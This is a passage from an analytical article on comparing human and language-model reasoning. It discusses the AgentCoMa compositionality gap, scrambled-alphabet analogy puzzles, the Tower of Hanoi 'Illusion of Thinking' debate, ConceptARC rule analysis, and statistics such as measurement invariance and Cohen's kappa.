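The first number in brackets comes from the 5 percent significance level and the second from the 80 percent chance of success. The 0.31 is the variance of the difference between the two scores for one set. Adding 50 percent to allow for correlated answers gives about 1,600 sets, or 4,800 answers. If each person gave 12 answers, that would take 400 people, roughly nine times as many as AgentCoMa had.

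A non-inferiority test, which checks only whether people lose less than 5 points, would need about 290 people. It would also be the better choice if people really score about 4 points higher on composed questions, as they appeared to on AgentCoMa, because an equivalence test would then need many thousands of people to distinguish a gain of 4 points from a gain of 5.

Recruiting more people can't make up for having too few items if researchers want to draw conclusions about composed questions in general. If the true gap varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, using only 180 items would by itself leave a standard error of 1.5 points, however many people answered them. The equivalence test requires a total standard error of no more than about 1.7 points. Once the sample of people is large enough, writing another hundred items would therefore be more useful than recruiting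 another hundred people.

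## Why a model may solve the steps and fail the whole

On AgentCoMa, the 16 representative models lost 29 points on average when a choice and a calculation came in one question. The drop could come from a weakness in combining steps, but joining two questions also adds text and numbers, and leaves the solver to notice that a choice is needed. To find out which change caused the drop, researchers need control versions of the test that each change only one thing.

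| Possible cause of the loss | Control that would isolate it | Evidence from AgentCoMa |
|---|---|---|
| The question is longer | Make the sub-questions as long | Arithmetic sub-questions are already as long |
| Some numbers are irrelevant | Add those numbers to the choice sub-question | Accuracy on the choice fell by 7 points |
| The solver doesn't notice that a choice is needed | Tell the solver to choose first | A prompt to ask sub-questions cut the gap by 2 points |
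| The solver makes the right choice but doesn't use it | Supply the right choice partway through the answer | None |
| This type of question is unfamiliar | Train on similar questions | A familiarity score, but no training |
| The answer gets cut off | Allow longer answers | None |
| Only the composed question is ambiguous | Have several people answer it | One person answered each question |

### Longer questions and irrelevant numbers

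Length alone explains little of the gap. The arithmetic sub-questions and the composed questions both average about 440 to 450 characters, and the models got 90 percent of the arithmetic right. The arithmetic sub-questions also include irrelevant numbers, such as the six hammers in the garage.

The choice sub-questions are shorter, at about 290 characters, and leave those numbers out, so Alazraki and colleagues wrote longer versions. One item asks which floor someone can mop, a tiled one in the kitchen or a carpeted one in the bedroom. The longer version adds the rooms' dimensions, 3.5 by 4 metres for the kitchen and 4.5 by 5 for the bedroom, which don't affect the answer.

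| Models | Choice alone | Choice with irrelevant numbers | Loss, in points | Compositionality gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with up to 8 billion parameters | 78.2% | 65.7% | 12.5 | 33 |
| Ten larger models | 94.1% | 90.0% | 4.1 | 26 |
| All 16 | 88.1% | 80.8% | 7.3 | 29 |

The irrelevant numbers distracted the models, especially the small ones. To estimate how much of the gap distraction explains, we can lower each group's both-correct rate in proportion to its loss on the choices. The gap then shrinks to about 22 points for both the small and the large models. Distraction could therefore explain why small models had a larger gap, but most of the gap remains in both groups.

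### Asking sub-questions and reversing the steps

Alazraki and colleagues also tried self-ask, a prompt in which the model writes its own sub-questions and answers them before giving a final answer. The prompt included two solved examples in this format. In one, about stacking plates, the first sub-question is which two plates are at the top, and the second is how thick they are together.

Self-ask raised average accuracy on the composed questions only from 51 to 53 percent, which narrowed the gap from 29 points to 27. Ten models improved, two stayed the same and four got worse. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11 points, while Art 3B lost 14.

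This is evidence against the idea that models only need a reminder to break the question up, but a model can follow the format and still ask the wrong sub-question. For example, if it first asks how many tools there are, it will still count the hammers. Researchers would have to read the sub-questions to see how often the models asked about the choice.

In every AgentCoMa item the choice comes first, so a model that goes straight to the calculation will skip the choice. Alazraki and colleagues wrote 30 questions in which the calculation comes first and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. In one, Marika wants to spend the rest of her life travelling, either for two years in each of 75 countries or for three months in each of 195. The first plan takes 150 years and the second almost 49, so only the second fits into a lifetime.

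Llama got 76.7 percent of the calculations, 70.0 percent of the choices and 36.7 percent of the composed questions right. It must have got both steps right for between 46.7 and 70.0 percent of the questions, which is 10 to 33 points above its composed score. So there seems to be a gap in this order too, but 36.7 percent is only 11 correct answers, with a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 54 percent. The reversed questions also needed at least two calculations, so the order wasn't the only change.

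### What happened inside the models

Alazraki and colleagues think models fail because their training data contained few questions that mix everyday knowledge with arithmetic, so the models treat such questions as plain arithmetic. The researchers looked for evidence of this in three ways.

They first used a score called Min-K%++ to measure how familiar the questions were to the models. It averages a normalised measure of how well a model predicted the tokens it found hardest to predict. A low score suggests that the model saw little similar text in training. The composed questions scored lower than either type of sub-question, for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

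Small differences in wording might produce the same result. The arithmetic sub-question about the garage names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower twice, and a repeated word is easier to predict. Even if the composed questions are less familiar, that doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the errors. A better test would be to train one copy of a model on several hundred mixed questions and another on the same number of separate steps, then see whether the first copy's gap closes more on new mixed questions.

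The second analysis concerned attention, the process by which a model gives different weights to earlier pieces of text as it writes the next one. Alazraki and colleagues measured the share of this weight that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the question while writing its answer. The share was 71.49 percent for choices, 72.20 for arithmetic and 70.75 for composed questions. All the differences were statistically significant, but the largest was less than 1.5 points, about half the standard deviation among the composed questions. Answers to composed questions also tend to be longer, which may affect the share.

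Third, in each of two models, they identified the neurons, or small units in the network, that contributed most to how the model represents the correct answer to a question.

| Questions compared | Overlap in Llama 3.1 8B | Overlap in GeneralReasoner 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Composed and arithmetic | 39% | 54% |
| Composed and choice | 3% | 10% |
| Arithmetic and choice | 3% | 9% |

Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the models fail to activate the neurons they need for the choice. But in the garage item, the composed question and the arithmetic sub-question have almost the same wording and the same answer, 5, while the answer to the choice is a list of tools. The method uses the correct answer rather than what the model wrote, so the overlap in neurons might look the same in a model that solved every composed question.

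Researchers could test whether the overlap is related to errors by comparing the composed questions that a model solved with those it failed. A correlation wouldn't show that the overlap causes errors, because a hard question could cause both the unusual neuron activity and the wrong answer. To test for a cause, researchers could boost the choice neurons while the model works on composed questions and check whether it answers more of them correctly. They would also need to boost an equal number of random neurons for comparison. Both models are small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

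### Noticing the choice and using it

The choice sub-question asks *which* items go in the cabinet, so the need for a choice is explicit. In the arithmetic sub-question, that choice is already made. A model could therefore answer both correctly without having to recognize for itself that a choice is needed, as it must when the composed question asks *how many*.

Researchers could test this by adding progressively stronger hints to the composed question.

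| Addition to the question about the garage | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Check your answer carefully." | The model was careless |
| "Some questions need both an everyday choice and a calculation." | It didn't expect two steps |
| "First decide which items are electrical." | It missed this particular choice |
| The start of an answer, listing the three correct tools | It chose badly when it also had to calculate |

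A model that still fails when given the correct list isn't using the result of the first step. If its accuracy rises to about its score on the arithmetic alone, the problem is in noticing the choice or making it.

Llama 3.3 70B's mistake on the question about sports medals suggests that a model can fail the whole question without skipping the choice or losing its result. Llama went through each event in turn, so it did not skip the choice, and it correctly added up the events it chose. Its mistake was choosing basketball. Reading every failed answer would show how common this kind of mistake is. The 16 models failed about 1,400 composed questions in total, and a few people could sort those answers by type of mistake in a week or two.

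The second hint in the table resembles the sentence that was in the human workers' instructions but not in the models' prompt. Both solved examples in that prompt required a choice and then a calculation, so the models had examples of the pattern but no instruction to look for it.

A fair test would give the sentence to half of the workers and to the models in half of their runs. The sentence explains part of the human lead if it helps the models or if people do worse without it. If leaving it out lowered people's accuracy on composed questions from 83 to 73 percent, researchers would need about 265 answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. That would take 45 workers per group answering six composed questions each, and somewhat more if answers from the same person are correlated.

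### Answers cut short and ambiguous questions

The 2,048-token limit may have cut off some reasoning models' answers. Suppose a model never makes a mistake, but the limit cuts off 5 percent of its answers to each sub-question and 20 percent of its answers to composed questions. Its both-correct rate is about 90 percent and its composed accuracy 80 percent, so it appears to have a 10-point gap.

Researchers could repeat the test with a limit of 32,000 tokens and record which answers the models finish. Dropping the unfinished answers from the existing results would be worse, because models probably write the longest answers to the questions they find hardest. The limit probably doesn't explain the gap for instruction-tuned models, which is equally large, but it could explain much of the gap for individual reasoning models.

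A composed question can also contain an ambiguity that lowers the score only when the answer is a number. In one AgentCoMa item, a traveller from London visits Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Cambodia and Mongolia, and needs three vaccines for each new continent. The total is nine if North and South America are separate continents and six if they are one, as schools in some countries teach. A model asked only which continents are new could answer "the Americas and Asia", and the GPT-4o grader might accept it. The program that checks the composed answer would mark six as wrong.

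The human scores are the best evidence that such cases are rare. People solved 82.8 percent of the composed questions, so most of the questions must be clear enough. But each question got only one human answer, so nobody knows which ones people would disagree on. Collecting ten answers to each of the 180 composed questions would take 150 workers, at 12 questions per worker. Researchers could then recalculate the models' gap using only the questions on which at least nine people agreed.

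### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

The dispute over letter puzzles, which test reasoning by analogy, shows how hard it is to tell which step has failed. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter puzzle. Critics suspected that the model relied on similar puzzles in its training data, and they scrambled the alphabet to test this.

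*Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) uses an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. In this alphabet, if b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c should become p d i s, because n comes right after t and s right after c. A harder version replaces the last letter with the one two places later in the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others in which symbols replaced the letters. Some puzzles also changed the pattern between the example and the question, for instance by reversing the order of the letters. They recruited 263 people on Prolific, who each solved 14 puzzles.

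| Changes to the pattern | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

These scores are averages over the ordinary and altered alphabets. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse when the alphabet was altered. On the hardest puzzles, both did badly with every alphabet. In the second row, GPT-3's score leaves out the symbol puzzles, which people found especially hard, so it looks closer to the human score than it should.

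Lewis and Mitchell showed people a solved example first. They tried similar instructions on the models, but a shorter prompt without the example worked better for all three. A more serious difference is that the models had to answer immediately, while people had time to work the puzzle out.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the models had failed at counting positions in the alphabet. They gave Hodel and West's alphabet to GPT-4 and to nearly 200 people, who solved six puzzles each.

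GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 percent of the puzzles. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people (p = 0.92), although a high p-value doesn't prove that the two are equal. The version with code solved only 22.5 percent when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code. Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4 less than code did, and it still did worse than people. When asked how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two places in either direction, GPT-4 was right only 10.8 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing among those distances.

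In the 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles that used neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 that used letters two apart. On one type of puzzle, it failed nine times out of ten because it assumed that the distance between the letters was one instead of using code to measure it. The one time it measured the distance, it got the answer right. Its results were almost the same with a new alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorised the puzzles.

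Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, because nobody has to know that b is the sixth letter to solve the example above. Seeing which letter comes next is enough, and their models could usually do that. In the altered alphabets, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97 percent of the time, even when one of the letters had moved.

The two sides tested different steps. Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter follows t, while Webb and colleagues asked how far apart t and n are. To solve the puzzle, a model has to recognise the relationship in the example and then apply it to the new letters. GPT-4 seems to have been good at applying the relationship and bad at recognising it. If recognising the relationship is part of reasoning by analogy, GPT-4 failed at analogy, at least in this alphabet. If recognising it is just counting, that step is an auxiliary demand, separate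 from the ability the test should measure.

The code removes two difficulties at once, so it can't show which one made the model fail. It counts the letters and turns them into numbers, which changes an unfamiliar puzzle about t and n into a familiar one about 9 and 10. Webb and colleagues accept this and compare it to how people solve a new problem by relating it to one they know. Researchers could separate the two difficulties by telling the model only that n comes right after t, without using numbers. If the model then solved the puzzle, its difficulty would have been in recognising that relationship.

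Some of the wrong answers also followed a reasonable rule. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. In the preprint, 23 of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code followed such an alternative rule. Counting them as correct would raise its score from 58 to 78 percent. In an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell, a similar share of people's errors did so, 39 percent, so ambiguity lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and people.

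Newer models can do much better. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of them 600 puzzles at each distance, again in a single scrambled alphabet.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
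| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5 percent with letters two places apart, so four of the five models beat them. Long and colleagues tested no people and treat that score only as a reference point. GPT-5.4's results show that failure on these puzzles is not inherent to language models, but they don't show why GPT-4 failed, because newer models may be better at both counting and analogies. Hodel and West's puzzles have also been online since 2023, so later models could have trained on them.

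### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 concerned much longer problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and taking people across a river.

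Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the ordinary V3. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

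In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. The clearest error was in the river puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat. The boat held three people in puzzles with four or more pairs, but a boat that size makes the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs. The models scored zero on these impossible puzzles, so those results have to be thrown out. The results for up to five pairs still count.

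Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. Each move in a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens to list, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. When someone else repeated the experiment, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". It isn't clear how often this happened in the Apple study, which kept only answers that followed the requested format.

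Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves to write out. They almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. However, this program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model may simply remember it. Lawsen's test shows that the models knew a method, while Shojaee and colleagues tested whether they could carry one out, so both results can be right. Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving models an explicit algorithm didn't help them, as we would expect if they had trouble carrying it out.

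In the Tower of Hanoi, a small chance of error on each move can be enough to make a model's success rate collapse as disks are added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table assumes that a model has the same chance of getting each move right and can't correct its mistakes.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable | Success if each move is 99% reliable |
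|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | About 0% |

A model that gets 99 percent of moves right would solve the puzzle 73 percent of the time with five disks but only 8 percent of the time with eight, even if it reasons equally well on both. It would still be a poor choice for a job that needs 255 correct moves in a row. To test whether its reasoning breaks down, researchers could show the model positions from early and late in a long solution and ask only for the next move. If it does equally well on both, accumulated errors are the more likely explanation. Researchers could also use the simulator to separate answers that break a rule from those that are correct until they stop.

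The models in this dispute date from the first half of 2025, and later ones can carry out longer procedures. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 did more than 2,100 steps of looking up and adding numbers in a single turn. That is more than the 2,047 moves that 11 disks require, but the task is different, so the result may not carry over.

The dispute also provides little evidence about how models compare with people. Lawsen gives no human scores, and the human results that Shojaee and colleagues discuss come from a mathematics competition, where people did better on the 2025 problems than on those from 2024 while models did worse. Many people would probably fail a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi too if they had to write out all 1,023 moves without a mistake, which would take 85 minutes at five seconds a move. A real set of disks would make the task easier, because people could see the current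 position and would notice if they were about to put a large disk on a small one. A fair comparison would therefore give a board that updates after each move to both people and models, or to neither.

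## What equal scores leave unknown about how an answer was reached

On AgentCoMa, UniReason 14B got both steps right as often as people did when the steps were asked separately, but it scored far lower than people on questions that combined them. Someone who saw only the scores for the separate steps might conclude that the model and the people were equally good at the combined questions.

Even when people and models take a test under the same conditions, going from "same score" to "same ability" requires three assumptions:

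1. The test measures the same thing in people and models.
2. Its questions represent the wider task.
3. Correct answers come from the reasoning that the test's designers intended.

### Measurement invariance

Suppose people and models take a five-question test of everyday arithmetic.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Phone bill with two irrelevant numbers | 95% | 50% |
| Recipe with one irrelevant number | 95% | 70% |
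| Splitting a restaurant bill | 90% | 90% |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 70% | 95% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 50% | 95% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

People lose most of their marks on long calculations, while models lose most of theirs by using numbers they should ignore. The tie therefore depends on the mix of questions. With a second four-digit multiplication of the same difficulty, people would average 75 percent and models 82.5 percent. A second phone-bill question instead would reverse those scores.

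A test has measurement invariance if its questions measure the same thing in every group that takes it. People and models of equal ability should then have the same chance of answering each question correctly:

P(correct | ability, person) = P(correct | ability, model).

If the two groups in the example have equal ability, only the restaurant bill meets this condition. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups. It is necessary for claims about ability, but an employer whose work has the same mix of questions as the test can expect people and models to do that work equally well, whatever the reasons for their mistakes.

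To check for invariance, researchers estimate how hard each question is for each group, adjust for the groups' overall ability, and look for questions that are still unusually hard for one group. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did this for language models that took the same tests in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, 48.3 percent of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Across this and a second benchmark, the average shift would lower a 50 percent chance of success to about 28 percent or raise it to about 72 percent. The study tested no people, but if translation alone can change difficulty this much, switching from models to people could plausibly change it at least as much.

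The check needs many people and many models to answer the same questions. AgentCoMa has only one human answer per question, so nobody can run it on the published scores. The check would also miss an irrelevant difficulty that affected models on every question, such as an awkward answer format, because the models would just appear less able.

### Comparing mistakes question by question

Researchers can also ask whether a person and a model fail on the same questions. Two test-takers who each get 80 percent right will often have the same result by chance, so the measure has to correct for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If the test-takers' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, chance alone would give them the same result, both right or both wrong, on a share of questions equal to

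*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share on which they actually had the same result, then

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)/(1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

If two test-takers each score 80 percent and their mistakes are independent, they should both be right on about 64 percent of the questions and both be wrong on about 4 percent, for an expected total of 68 percent. On a test of 100 questions, each makes 20 mistakes, and κ, which compares the observed total with the expected one, depends on how many of those mistakes fall on the same questions.

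| Questions both got wrong | Questions with the same result | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image recognition. The neural networks of the time made very similar mistakes to one another, but on two of three kinds of altered image, the overlap between their mistakes and people's was close to zero.

People don't always make the same mistakes as each other either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual elements, the average κ between pairs of human observers was 0.489, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a κ of 0.45 would therefore resemble a person about as much as another person does. Kang and colleagues found only modest agreement between 20 models and the human consensus on questions about images. Disagreement among people didn't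 explain this modest agreement when they could look at the images for as long as they liked.

Two test-takers can use the same strategy and still have a κ near zero if their mistakes are random slips, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they argue that a κ of zero means different strategies. For example, two people who add long columns of figures by the same method may slip on different columns. The measure also counts any two wrong answers to a question as agreement. On the AgentCoMa question about the garage, a person who left out the extension cords and a model that counted every tool would both be wrong, but for different reasons.

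### From the test to the wider task

Social scientists call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, which means they can measure it only indirectly. Kearns explains that scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate with each other more than with scores on tests of something else. If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicts its score on another no better than its score on a geography quiz does, it is hard to say that either benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

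A model's score can also fail to carry over to new questions of the same kind. Lappin describes this for inference tests, where the solver decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a sentence about several males playing soccer. Language models do well compared with people on questions similar to their training examples, but their accuracy drops quickly on questions from other sources. A tie with people on the familiar questions would then overstate how well the model does the task in general.

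### ConceptARC: correct answers and unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, first posted in October 2025) examined whether correct answers came from the intended reasoning. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the same format as ARC but simpler. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

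OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to give the output grid and the rule behind it. They received the puzzles once as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9, and once as images. The human results came from an earlier experiment on Prolific, in which people saw images and explained their rule after answering correctly. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

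In one puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. One person gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the digits that happened to stand for the colours.

The table shows the results with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The last column combines the published percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

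| Test-taker and format | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, images | 73.0% | 7% | At least 54% |
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14% |

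With text input, o3 scored 2.6 points higher than people, but it gave an unintended or wrong rule for more than a quarter of its correct grids. Its 20-point lead over Claude disappears if we count intended rules instead of correct grids. With images, accuracy fell sharply, but all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Accuracy therefore overstates how often the models found the intended rule on text and understates it on images.

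The 7 percent figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind 19 percent of people's correct answers. If all of those answers relied on unintended or wrong rules, the human share would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's and above Claude's on text. If such rules were as common among them as among the classified answers, the share would be 9 percent. The 9 percent figure is more plausible, since an unclear explanation is only weak evidence of an unusual rule, but the size of the difference between people and models depends on which figure is right.

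People also never saw the digits that stand for colours, so they couldn't take some shortcuts, such as sorting colours by number. o3 relied on unintended or wrong rules just as often with images as with digits, but it could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, so this result doesn't settle whether the shortcuts depend on the digits. Nobody has tested whether people who get the digits take the same shortcuts.

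The unintended rules fit every example in the puzzle, so Beger and colleagues don't regard them as mistakes. Such a rule is a problem when it fails on the next grid. In a preliminary test on ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so part of the original score depended on the digits. The model may have used numerical shortcuts, or it may have processed symbols less well because it had trained on many grids written as digits.

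### What newer models do

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each has three worked examples and ten test grids, so a model has to apply its rule ten times. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model tested, got 63.5 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2 percent.

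A model can fail this stricter standard even when it has found the right rule. If it found the right rule every time but drew only 90 percent of grids correctly, it would complete all ten in 35 percent of the puzzles. So 23.2 percent underestimates the share of rules Qwen found, and 93.2 percent probably overestimates it, because a partly correct rule can work on one easy grid. Faulty puzzles don't seem to be the main cause of the failures, since at least one model solved each of the ten grids in 68.9 percent of the puzzles.

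Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of abstraction inside the models. They compared Qwen's internal representations of puzzles that require operations such as moving or recolouring objects. The representations of two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than those of two puzzles with different operations in 73.4 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6 percent. Qwen therefore seems to represent operations in a fairly general way, but the study doesn't establish that it uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

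More capable models took a different test in September 2026. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to use the rule of an ARC puzzle in five ways:

- write it as a program
- pick out which new examples follow it
- invent an example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The three models named here solved 84 to 89 percent of the original puzzles. Across all five models, requiring success on all five tasks lowered the score by 25 to 52 points. Even models that had written a correct program often gave answers that conflicted with it in the other tasks.

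Part of this drop comes from mistakes adding up over five tasks, and chance matters too. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort.

Neither of these studies compares newer models' rules with people's. The 2026 results suggest that models can still solve a puzzle without being able to use its rule reliably, but we don't know whether they still rely on unintended rules more often than people do. People might also struggle to do all five tasks, especially to work backwards from an output.

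### People and models can make the same mistakes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used short everyday scenarios to test the assumption that people solve problems by the intended reasoning and only models take shortcuts. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali, who turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. It is still north, because Ali's turning doesn't move the painting. They gave 433 such questions, each with two possible answers, to 46 models and 142 people. Each person answered 55 of them.

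People were right only 71 percent of the time. They averaged 64 percent on questions about the compass direction of distant places, such as Chicago, and 58 percent for nearby objects, such as a painting. Models showed the same differences. Across the 22 groups of questions, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with Google's Gemma 4 12B's preference for the right answer. Changing a single word could make both people and models fail.

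Some of the human mistakes may be reasonable interpretations. In one scenario, a drink or dish is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The answer marked correct is that it gets colder, because it isn't on the stove. 79 percent of people chose this answer for coffee, but fewer than 1 percent did for stew. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so almost everyone must have read the stew question the same way. They may have assumed the stove was heating the stew, since there would be little other reason to mention it. A model that also answers "warmer" may have learned the same assumption from human writing.

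The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, while Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, scored 61 percent. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that makes few mistakes can't share many with people. If a person gets 71 percent of questions right and a model gets 90 percent, κ would be only 0.43 even if the person missed every question the model missed. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, so it may have found the same questions difficult but still solved them.

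*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) argues that a model of human thinking must reproduce both people's accuracy and their errors. That is a sensible requirement for a psychological theory, but for most practical purposes, a model that avoids common human mistakes is better than one that shares them.

### What shared mistakes say about mechanism

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, responding to the particular details of a situation as well as its abstract structure. They support this by examining attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text a model is reading. Some heads mattered more when a detail changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain, and others when the relation changed, such as north becoming south.

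Switching off the attention heads most sensitive to details quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the same number of heads sensitive to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held on average across 15 models. This is good evidence that the models' humanlike answers depend on components that respond to details.

Experiments that switch off parts of a model to see which answers change are much weaker evidence about how people reason, because nobody can do the same to a participant's brain. Two systems can also give the same answers by different methods. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that put any list in the same order but take different steps to do it. Language models learn from text written by people, so they could pick up human mistakes without sharing the process that caused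 them.

The participants came from Mechanical Turk in January 2025, so some of the human answers could have come from chatbots. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a separate group of participants whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's and found none. That check would catch a few people who copied everything, but it could miss many people who each used a chatbot occasionally.

The study's criticism of a double standard is more convincing. If failing after a one-word change proves that models don't really reason, it proves the same about people, so a fair test of robustness has to give the reworded questions to both. Even then, a stable score doesn't guarantee the intended reasoning, because a shortcut can still work if the rewording keeps the detail it relies on.

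### Asking for the reasoning

A stated rule can reveal a shortcut that can't be seen in a correct answer, but the test-taker may not have used that rule to find the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules matched the grids they gave as answers, including incorrect ones, in 92 to 98 percent of cases, so the rules were probably related to the answers. But a model could still have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it.

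People's explanations may not show how they reached an answer either. Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier research in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistook 798 for an odd number, and many who got it right said that it was "less even" than 400. The rule they stated can't fully explain their judgements. In a follow-up to the study of everyday scenarios, participants retried questions they had got wrong, often gave the same wrong answer, and then justified it. People who write an explanation after making a choice may be defending the choice rather than reporting how they made it.

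Classifying explanations is also difficult. Four people who independently classified 192 ConceptARC rules agreed 85 percent of the time on average, with a κ of 0.70. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), raters who had to say why a model's reasoning had failed agreed much less, with a κ of 0.09, or 0.18 excluding a round of questions that included corrupted translations. They agreed far more on whether the answers were correct. A single explanation may also be unrepresentative. When the ConceptARC models attempted 48 puzzles three times each, their rules fell into the same category every time for only about 55 percent of the puzzles.

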